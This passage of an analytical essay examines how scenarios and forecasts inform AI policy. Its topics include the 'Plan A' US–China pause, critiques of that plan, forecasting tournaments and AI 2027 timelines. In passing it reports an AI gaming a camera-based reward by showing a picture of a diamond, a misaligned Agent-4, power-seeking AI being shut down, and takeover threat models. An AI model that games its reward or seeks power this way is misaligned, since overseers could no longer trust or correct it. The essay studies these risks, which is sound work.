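He next tried the harder case, in which researchers have solved alignment. In this story, companies could build truthful AI but don't, because it makes them and their customers look bad. Their staff come to believe that the flattering AI is reliable. A few people keep truthful advisers, but they own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose every vote. He found this story more convincing than he had expected, then thought of reasons to doubt it. AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and this truthfulness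 may carry over to other subjects. Employees also have strong reasons to want the truth. He ended up thinking the danger was real but not large.

It is hard to know how much Davidson's surprise should count. He may have found a route he had overlooked, in which case he was right to take the outcome more seriously. But picturing a route also tends to make it seem more likely, as the forecasters in Tetlock's exercise on Canada found, and a person can't tell the two apart by how they feel. It helps that Davidson checked each version for weak points, but it would have helped more if he had written down beforehand what would change his mind. The RAND team did that, so when they reported a possible exception to their hypothesis, readers could see that it counted against what the team had set out to show.

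Davidson gives only one figure. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as the dangers he fears more. That guess covers the whole class of such outcomes, and he didn't calculate it from the story.

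## Can writing a scenario expose a plan that only moves the problem?

Writing a scenario can test a proposed remedy as well as a warning. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, challenges anyone with a proposal for managing advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better, a test it calls *scenario scrutiny*. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a government in the story would gain by breaking a treaty, the writer has to let it break the treaty or explain why it doesn't.

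### Retraining, racing and suing

Workers displaced by earlier machines mostly found new kinds of jobs, so some people propose that governments offer retraining again. The AI Futures Project asks what happens if AI does all knowledge work. Office workers might move to manual jobs, or to jobs where customers want a human being. Anyone writing this scenario then has to say whether there are enough of those jobs, and how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do the manual work. An advocate who answers by naming another kind of job each time, although the same AI progress threatens all of them, is playing a shell game in the strict sense. But someone who says that patients will always insist on human nurses is making a claim others can check.

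Another popular plan is to beat China to AGI. The essayist Gwern Branwen asks, "Then what?" Suppose America wins and China starts a crash programme that will catch up in a year. America could spend that year hacking Chinese laboratories, seeking approval for air strikes, selling China a licence or enjoying the economic growth. Someone who says winning will make America safe has moved the hard part into that year without saying what America would do. If they add that the AGI will work out what to do, they are relying on a system that its makers built in a hurry and may not be able to trust.

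Liability law would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which makes its research 50 times faster but may be misaligned, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice, although it might have prevented some risky releases earlier. But liability isn't a shell game if its supporters are worried about criminals misusing AI, because courts would still exist afterwards to award damages. The AI Futures Project accepts this defence, but objects when people who fear a race and misaligned AI propose liability as the answer.

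Some proposals are too vague even to move the problem. Someone can call for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" without knowing who would do what. Modest proposals deserve an easier test, since nobody expects them to solve everything. The team suggests looking for a story in which the policy changes the outcome, then asking how likely that story is and how much the writer had to contrive events to reach that outcome.

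### The treaty that needed an invention

The team's best example comes from a later scenario of its own, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had built an AI that programs better than any human. The team realised that neither country would trust the other without a way to check compliance, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So it added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. This also changed the policies the team wanted governments to pursue now.

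The first draft had only moved the problem. It relied on a treaty to end the race and on a technology that hadn't been invented to deal with cheating. An essay could have called for "a verified agreement" without anyone noticing that the technology was missing. But this is only one case, reported by people who recommend the method, and an arms-control expert might have spotted the gap without a story.

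### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the finished scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* calls the course it describes Plan A because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The authors stipulate that America makes only good choices, but every other country has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when that serves its interests. This is reasonable in advice addressed to the American government, but it means the authors didn't require believable behavior from one of the two governments the plan most depends on.

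In the story, the candidates in the 2028 presidential election debate five options:

| Option | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| Plan D | Races ahead as fast as possible |
| Plan C | Slows down by a few months, but stays ahead of China |
| Plan B | Slows down a little and holds China back, by export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| Plan A | Agrees with China on a slow, verified increase in AI's abilities |
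| Plan S | Shuts AI development down, probably by a deal with China |

Under Plan A, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The chips go to data centres that both sides can inspect, and companies have to publish their research. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses development when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. These systems then spend years working on alignment, while guards and monitoring keep them contained.

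The plan depends most on China agreeing and on neither side being able to cheat. According to the plan, China would agree because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. By the plan's estimates, inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce a dangerous superintelligence. That estimate is also why the pause isn't meant to last forever.

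The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarised an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. He thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even then. In August 2026, his interviewer at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that he had raised his own estimate of adoption from 15% to 18% after an incident involving an OpenAI system. On those figures, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is

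0.18 × 0.85 ≈ 15%.

A plan can be worth recommending even if governments are unlikely to adopt it. Doctors advise patients to stop smoking even when most of them won't. But the plan's merits also depend on what would happen if governments adopted it and then abandoned it.

The plan also relies on the state to redistribute wealth, which is the first reply Kulveit kept hearing. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a "citizen's dividend" supports the rest. Alexander asks what would give politicians the will to make good decisions. The authors hope that trustworthy AI forecasters will show voters and politicians which policies work. Citizens would know from good forecasts what to demand, but they would still lack the leverage they lose when nobody needs their labour.

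### If the deal breaks down

Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A, but in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* he compares it to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. The plan holds back software while the world keeps building chips. By his reading of the plan's figures, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If someone then breaks the deal, AI can improve itself far faster than it could have without a deal.

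How much faster depends on the effect of each tenfold increase in computing power. Davidson takes the authors' estimate to be a factor of about 5, while Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it might be about 3. After *n* tenfold increases, the speed-up is 5ⁿ or 3ⁿ. An explosion in AI abilities that would have taken a year without the extra chips would then take:

| Year the deal breaks | Growth in computing power | Factor of 5 per tenfold increase | Factor of 3 per tenfold increase |
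|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

These times are probably too short, because some experiments take a week no matter how many chips a laboratory has. But even a few months would leave governments little time to react.

Under the proposed solution, *mutually assured compute destruction*, America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could easily destroy the other's if the deal failed. The chips would also have remote kill switches.

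Davidson doubts that either country would notice the other cheating and act within days. He worries most that the country that had been cheated would choose not to act. If America cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. To stop America from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots, and retaliation would destroy most of China's own physical economy. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work by preventing a first strike, but here it would discourage China from enforcing the deal.

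This comes close to a shell game. The deal prevents the race, the threat of destruction protects the deal, and the threat depends on leaders being willing to wreck their own economies. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. But then the plan needs trustworthy AI to protect the deal while researchers are still learning how to make AI trustworthy. The authors deserve some credit for describing each step precisely enough for Davidson to find the weak one.

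Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan could work without this mechanism, though with more risk. He also thinks frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that a prearranged way to destroy the data centres would be less likely to start a world war.

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, which is to stop building chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. That would leave fewer chips for a sudden advance in software to exploit. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that don't. He isn't sure which approach is better, but he points out that if software comes first, chips can be added later, whereas people will be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres once they are built.

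### Actors who are missing from the story

Other critics applied the authors' own question about incentives to people the story neglects. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the story treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places to put data centres, when both are sovereign countries that would bargain over the risks. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which matter to the chip supply, would bargain too.

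A reader of the project's announcement asked why the American government doesn't take over the AI companies. It has legal powers to do so, the companies are unpopular, and a president who believed in superintelligence would hardly want to leave it in private hands. Leaving out a takeover seems a serious omission, since the candidates in the story are already competing to offer dramatic ideas.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, complained that Plan A takes power from companies only to give it to governments. He wrote that the answer to concentrated power "is not to simply switch the actor who gets the reins". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American government can already commandeer a company or block its products. Under the plan, the public and foreign governments could at least see how companies train AI and what regulators do. In the comments,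 one author conceded that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, which is a real downside for anyone who expects them to handle it badly.

Their answer deals with secrecy better than with force. As Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a court can't restrain a president whose use of AI it can't see. But seeing an abuse doesn't give the court the power to stop it.

Kokotajlo himself has since found fault with the story because almost nothing important happens until America and China reach a deal. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first, because voters want that anyway and a working system at home would make a deal more likely. So the authors may have put the steps in the wrong order again, this time without noticing until after publication.

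### When one story of failure is enough

Christiano uses stories in a much stricter test. In a 2021 essay on his research method, he described proposing a way to train AI and then looking for a plausible story in which the resulting system is badly misaligned. If he finds one, he rejects or changes the proposal. Suppose people train an AI to guard a diamond by rewarding it whenever a camera shows the diamond. The AI might learn to put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. This story doesn't have to be likely to prove that the training doesn't reliably produce an honest guard.

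The conjunction rule doesn't help the scheme's defender here. Christiano is looking for a method that works in every plausible case, so a single exception refutes the method, even if the exception's details make it improbable. Scenario scrutiny, by contrast, requires only one plausible story in which the proposal helps.

If we swapped the two tests, neither would be much use. Every treaty would fail Christiano's, because somebody can always describe how it might collapse. Most training schemes would pass the AI Futures Project's, because it is easy to imagine that the AI turns out well. Christiano can be strict because he can reject an idea on paper with little effort and try another. A government has to choose among flawed options, and people can also describe how doing nothing might fail.

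### What a plan has shown when it passes

The test assumes that leaders follow their interests, and they often don't. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post gave Trump's tariffs as an example, and predicted that a public insult from Xi Jinping would change American AI policy even if the incentives stayed the same. A team member replied that equilibrium is only a sanity check. It counts against a plan if it needs a president to act against his interests, but the plan's author can still argue that he will. The reader's objection also applies to plans that pass the test, because an erratic leader might break a treaty that serves his interests.

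Writing a story can also make its author too confident. The team admits that a writer may still be confused about parts they passed over quickly, and that a future seems likelier once someone has described it in detail, an effect called the simulation heuristic. They recommend outside reviewers. Kokotajlo would like governments to go further and hold war games in which someone is assigned to break the plan. But the planners also have to accept the result. By his account, when the Japanese navy rehearsed its 1942 attack on Midway, the officer playing the Americans destroyed the Japanese fleet by waiting for it to the north. The planners dismissed this because they wrongly assumed that the Americans didn't know they were coming.

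Readers may waste time on details that don't matter, because a story doesn't show which ones do. Plan A includes long supplements meant to address this, with limited success. Davidson treats the destruction of data centres as central to the plan, while Kokotajlo calls it a fail-safe. Kokotajlo described complete openness about research as, in a sense, the foundation of the deal, but a Plan A author told a commenter that it was "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A". Because of such disagreements, critics can't easily tell whether they have refuted the plan or only one version of it.

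The team compares a successful story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client can fairly refuse to consider a builder who has no blueprint, but having one isn't enough reason to hire the builder. The story also takes its starting point for granted. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects superintelligence soon, but says that anyone who doesn't should want nothing like Plan A. Working out the deal with China carefully can't settle that disagreement.

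### Planning for several futures

Governments have long used stories for a different purpose. In *scenario planning*, officials compare several futures and look for policies that would make sense in more than one. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is meant to help British policymakers plan while the future of AI remains highly uncertain. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has five scenarios that range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes a workshop where 46 people from AI companies, trade unions and other organisations started from two very different futures and worked back to steps worth taking in 2026 in either case.

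Testing a policy against several scenarios guards against becoming attached to a single story. But planners often don't assign probabilities to their scenarios, so counting the ones in which a policy works can mislead. Suppose a retraining programme helps in four scenarios out of five and fails only when AI takes over nearly all work. If that fifth scenario has a 60% chance, the programme will probably fail.

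A policy can also pass because a different group makes it work in each scenario, such as employers in one, the state in another and charities in a third. That is a strength if each group could act in its own scenario. Planners can check this by writing out who would pay, with what money and why, in the scenario where people have the least bargaining power.

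## How do forecasters check a story against events?

Nobody can check the ending of a story set in 2100 for another 70 years or so, but forecasters can check some of its earlier steps much sooner. It is hard to choose steps that help predict the ending. For example, AI may well be booking flights by itself in 2030, but learning this might not help anyone judge whether AI will destroy humanity.

### Finding questions with earlier answers

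In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find informative steps. A *conditional tree* is a diagram that starts with today's estimate of how likely a distant outcome is and branches at each earlier event that would change the estimate. The outcome they studied was human extinction caused by AI, which they defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 before 2100.

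The team interviewed 21 experts, 13 of whom had worked on AI safety or governance, and three *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of short-term forecasts. Each person first gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that would make them much more worried and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030. They picked the best event, re-estimated the probability of extinction assuming it had happened, and did the same for two later dates. Other members of the team turned these ideas into 75 questions with exact conditions, so that people couldn't argue about the answers afterwards.

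Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic events that probably wouldn't happen. Such an event might change someone's opinion a lot, but a forecaster who waits for it will usually learn very little. The team therefore scored each question by its *value of information*, which depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would change the estimate.

The calculation uses the bits of surprise that Yudkowsky used to measure the cost of a story's details. The surprise a person should expect, on average, from the answer to a yes-or-no question is called its *entropy*. If *p* is the probability of "yes", the entropy is

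H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

A question's value is how much its answer would reduce the entropy of the main question on average. McCaslin and her colleagues express this as a percentage, where 100% means the answer would settle the main question.

For example, one superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance. He or she gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of banking, voting or travel by 2030, and would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if that happened. Half of this person's total risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%) therefore lay in that one unlikely event. If 2030 passed without it, the estimate should fall to about 0.05%. The entropies are

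- 0.0114 bits now, at 0.1%
- 0.469 bits if the event happens, at 10%
- 0.0062 bits if it doesn't, at 0.05%

The expected entropy after 2030 is

0.005 × 0.469 + 0.995 × 0.0062 ≈ 0.0085 bits

which is about 25% lower than 0.0114. A much likelier event can be worth far less. If something had a 40% chance of happening but would raise the estimate only from 0.1% to 0.12%, its value would be about 0.2%.

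### What would change people's minds

The team chose the most promising questions and put them to eight superforecasters who were sceptical of the danger and 11 experts who were worried about it. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction a 0.25% chance and the experts gave it 17%. Each expert answered only a few questions, so just four to six experts judged each one. The table shows how many times higher or lower people's estimates of extinction would become if an event happened:

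| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 1.9 | 13 |
| By 2030, AI systems buy over $1 million of goods or services a year on their own | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high, but alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention to safety | 4.2 | 1.3 |
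| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and aligned | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Both groups found the first event the most informative of those for 2030. It resembles the loss of influence that Kulveit and his colleagues fear, although here it served as a warning of extinction. However, the superforecasters' 13-fold increase came almost entirely from the person in the example above, whose estimate would rise 100-fold. Without that person, the question's average value for the group would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%.

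The last event would make the experts more worried and the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of an aligned system as a sign that nobody had built very capable AI. So two people can agree that a step in a story has happened and still disagree about whether it makes the ending more likely.

The rankings are very rough, and none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. The team had picked the question about AI buying things at random from the bottom half of an earlier ranking, yet it came second among the experts' questions for 2030. There is better evidence that the interviews were worth doing. For the superforecasters, interview questions that had answers by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites. But people write popular questions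 for other reasons, such as curiosity about when an AI will pass a famous test.

The experts also expected most of the useful evidence to arrive late. Their questions for 2050 and 2070 had an average value of 5.9%, compared with 0.6% for their 2030 questions. By their own estimates, they will be nearly as uncertain in 2030 as when they answered.

Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the probability of every combination of four events. Their average estimate for extinction was now 0.94%, because two of them had raised theirs about fourfold since the first survey. The team couldn't tell whether news about AI or the exercise itself had caused the change. The exercise may have, since Tetlock's experts on Canada also raised their estimates when they pictured many branching scenarios. Unlike those experts, the superforecasters had to make the probabilities of the combinations add up to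 100%.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction along with four of the most informative warning signs. McCaslin and her colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether people change their minds as much as they said they would.

### Two attempts to settle the matter by argument

The eight superforecasters had already spent a long time arguing with worried experts. The institute's first attempt to bring the two sides together was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They forecast the dangers from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises the result. The institute counted extinction by AI separately from extinction by any cause:

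| Median estimate, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

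The format may be partly to blame. Participants recalled that others often wrote hasty notes and that replies could take more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Knowing more about AI also can't fully explain the gap. About 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so a general sense of how fragile civilisation is may have influenced all three estimates.

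In April and May 2023 the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. The median sceptic gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 0.12% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 20%. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The worried group would be somewhat less worried if certain dangerous abilities still hadn't appeared by 2030, after years of further progress.

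The two groups' views were closer for periods extending beyond 2100, so part of their disagreement was about timing. A sceptic who expects trouble in 2300 might accept much of a story set in 2027.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 of 172 questions as resolved, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so their records so far give no reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100. Those estimates also date from 2022 and 2023, when AI was far less capable than it is now.

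### Percentages, odds and very small numbers

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin flip (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer for extinction by AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

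Both formats probably influenced the answers. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, and they see long odds when they read about lotteries. One reader of the results said that 0.1% feels like a low estimate and one in a thousand feels like a high one. Another thought the examples had more effect than the odds, because several of them were extremely unlikely. The institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which had more effect.

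An employee of the institute, giving a personal view, expected the format to affect the tournament's participants less, because most experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate 600-fold.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT* notes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. The commenter who gave his own story of disempowerment a 0.1% chance may have meant only that it was possible but very unlikely. If so, his figure is too imprecise to multiply by other numbers or to compare closely with someone else's 1%.

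### Putting a price on invented disasters

Insurers regularly estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. In 2024 the American government's terrorism insurance programme asked them to imagine a car bomb full of radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with a gentle wind blowing to the northeast. They had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Insurers needed the location and wind direction to work out which of their customers were downwind.

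*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for advanced AI. One team would write detailed stories of catastrophes, including their causes and what might have limited the damage. A separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how often each kind of event might happen and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process with new stories.

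The simplest version of their model adds up the losses from every catastrophe in a period:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random but at a steady average rate. Suppose the writers come up with two stories (the numbers are invented). In one, an AI-assisted cyberattack happens on average once in 50 years and costs $50 billion. In the other, an engineered plague happens once in 1,000 years and costs $2 trillion. The expected loss over ten years is

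10 × (0.02 × $50 billion + 0.001 × $2,000 billion) = $30 billion

Two-thirds of this comes from the plague, although it is 20 times less likely than the other event. In the model, there is also a 19% chance that at least one of the two events happens within the ten years. An insurer who looked only at past losses would have put the cost of both at zero, because neither has happened.

Carpenter and his colleagues show mathematically that, under certain assumptions about costs, their process gives better estimates than relying on history alone. They expect it to restrain pessimists too, since an underwriter who has to put a number on an implausible story can give it a very small one. They accept that the total will miss any catastrophe nobody has imagined.

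The advice to keep the writers and underwriters apart is sensible, because people who didn't invent a story have less reason to be attached to it. But it may not be enough, since the forecasters in Istanbul hadn't invented the invasion of Poland and still gave the story too high a probability. A steady average rate also poorly describes a technology that changes every few months, and the paper later discusses risks that emerge or change over time. The method suits sudden disasters best. If people lose their influence gradually, there may be no event to count or insurance claim to file.

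### How *AI 2027* compares with events

*AI 2027* gives dates for its steps, so readers can compare them with events. In one important step, AI speeds up AI research. In the autumn of 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the story.

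Max Harms predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* and call it too fast, but on this measure it was too slow. However, METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and a figure near the bottom of that range would shrink or remove the lead.

The authors' story did better here than their forecasting model. In August 2026, even the model's fastest version, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and his colleagues tried to find out why the model was wrong but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

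The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier throughout 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly in August, and a larger change in the same direction followed in November. Forecasters who move the same way three times in a row may have reacted too little each time, although in 2025 this team had moved its dates later.

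In November the team used several methods to estimate when AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Take the team's model and keep only the runs that match METR's figure | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
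| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods draw heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual or its staff exaggerate, several of the estimates will be wrong in the same way. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

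METR's report changed other people's forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz also notes many sceptics. Christiano's warning is about what could happen, so a year without a takeover wouldn't prove him wrong. But the AI Futures Project will have been clearly wrong if AI research hasn't sped up a great deal by 2028.

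### When a correct step supports the ending

When a story's early steps come true, that is a reason to trust its later steps more only if people who expected a different ending had also expected different early steps. Readers will naturally trust the later steps more even when this isn't so.

Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the view that AI will take control and 90% to the view that it won't. The first view gives a 90% chance that AI will be writing most of the code at leading laboratories by 2026. If the second view gives this an 80% chance, then seeing it happen should raise the reader's estimate of a takeover only to

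0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72) ≈ 11%

If the second view had given it a 20% chance, the estimate should rise to

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18) ≈ 33%

A correct prediction of rapid AI progress is strong evidence against the view that AI would stall, but weak evidence against the view that progress would be rapid and the outcome good. Buterin, for example, accepted the technology in *AI 2027* and disputed only what it would do to people. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view is compatible with rapid technical progress.

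The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same events until OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned. Even if all of those events happened on time, readers would have learned nothing about whether to expect the ending with the plague or the one with the loyal superintelligence. To tell which was more likely, they would have to look for an event that is likely in one ending and unlikely in the other, such as the government bringing in outside researchers.

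Waiting to see whether a story's ending happens settles little when that ending is unlikely. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 5%. If it doesn't happen, the outcome fits both forecasts and favours the first by a factor of only 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05. It would take about 60 separate events of this kind, none of which happened, to favour the first forecaster by a factor of 20.

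Extinction allows only one test. If humanity is still here in 2100, the superforecasters' 0.25% will have beaten the experts' 17% by a factor of

0.9975 / 0.83 ≈ 1.2

That would be slightly embarrassing for the experts, but they always thought survival was more likely. If humanity isn't here, nobody will keep score.

### Forecasts that people could score after 25 years

Forecasters can have some success at long range if they answer many similar questions about things that change slowly. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The predictions were about which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and which borders would change. To give forecasters a fair chance, the team chose subjects where 5% to 25%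 of cases change in 25 years. Nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years ahead, but anyone could see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a bomb.

Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. Everyone's accuracy fell with time, and it fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage. So expertise can still help after 25 years, but a good record on one subject doesn't guarantee a good record on another.

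Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists would have done even better if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but their advantage would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Even with dozens of forecasts from each person, the result could depend on whether a single event happened.

The study lists other weaknesses. The samples were small, the probability scale was flawed, and forecasters had little time to think. It also classified people as specialists by their education and professional identity, because it had no test of what they knew.

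The study also explains how to check a long-range forecast before anything has happened. If an event has a constant chance *f* each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening within *T* years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance of at least one over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. Adding the yearly figures (100%) or averaging them (1%) gives the wrong answer. By the same formula, a 0.1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe becomes about 7% by 2100. Anyone who gives 0.1% for both next year and the rest of the century is therefore either contradicting themselves or claiming that nearly all the risk falls within the next year.

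Tetlock and his colleagues would like rival schools of thought to stake their reputations on forecasts. Before an event, each side would say how far it would change its mind if its forecast was wrong, and a public scorecard would show who kept their word. In a dispute about AI, Buterin and Kokotajlo could each name something they expect by 2028 that the other doesn't, and say how much they would concede if it didn't happen.
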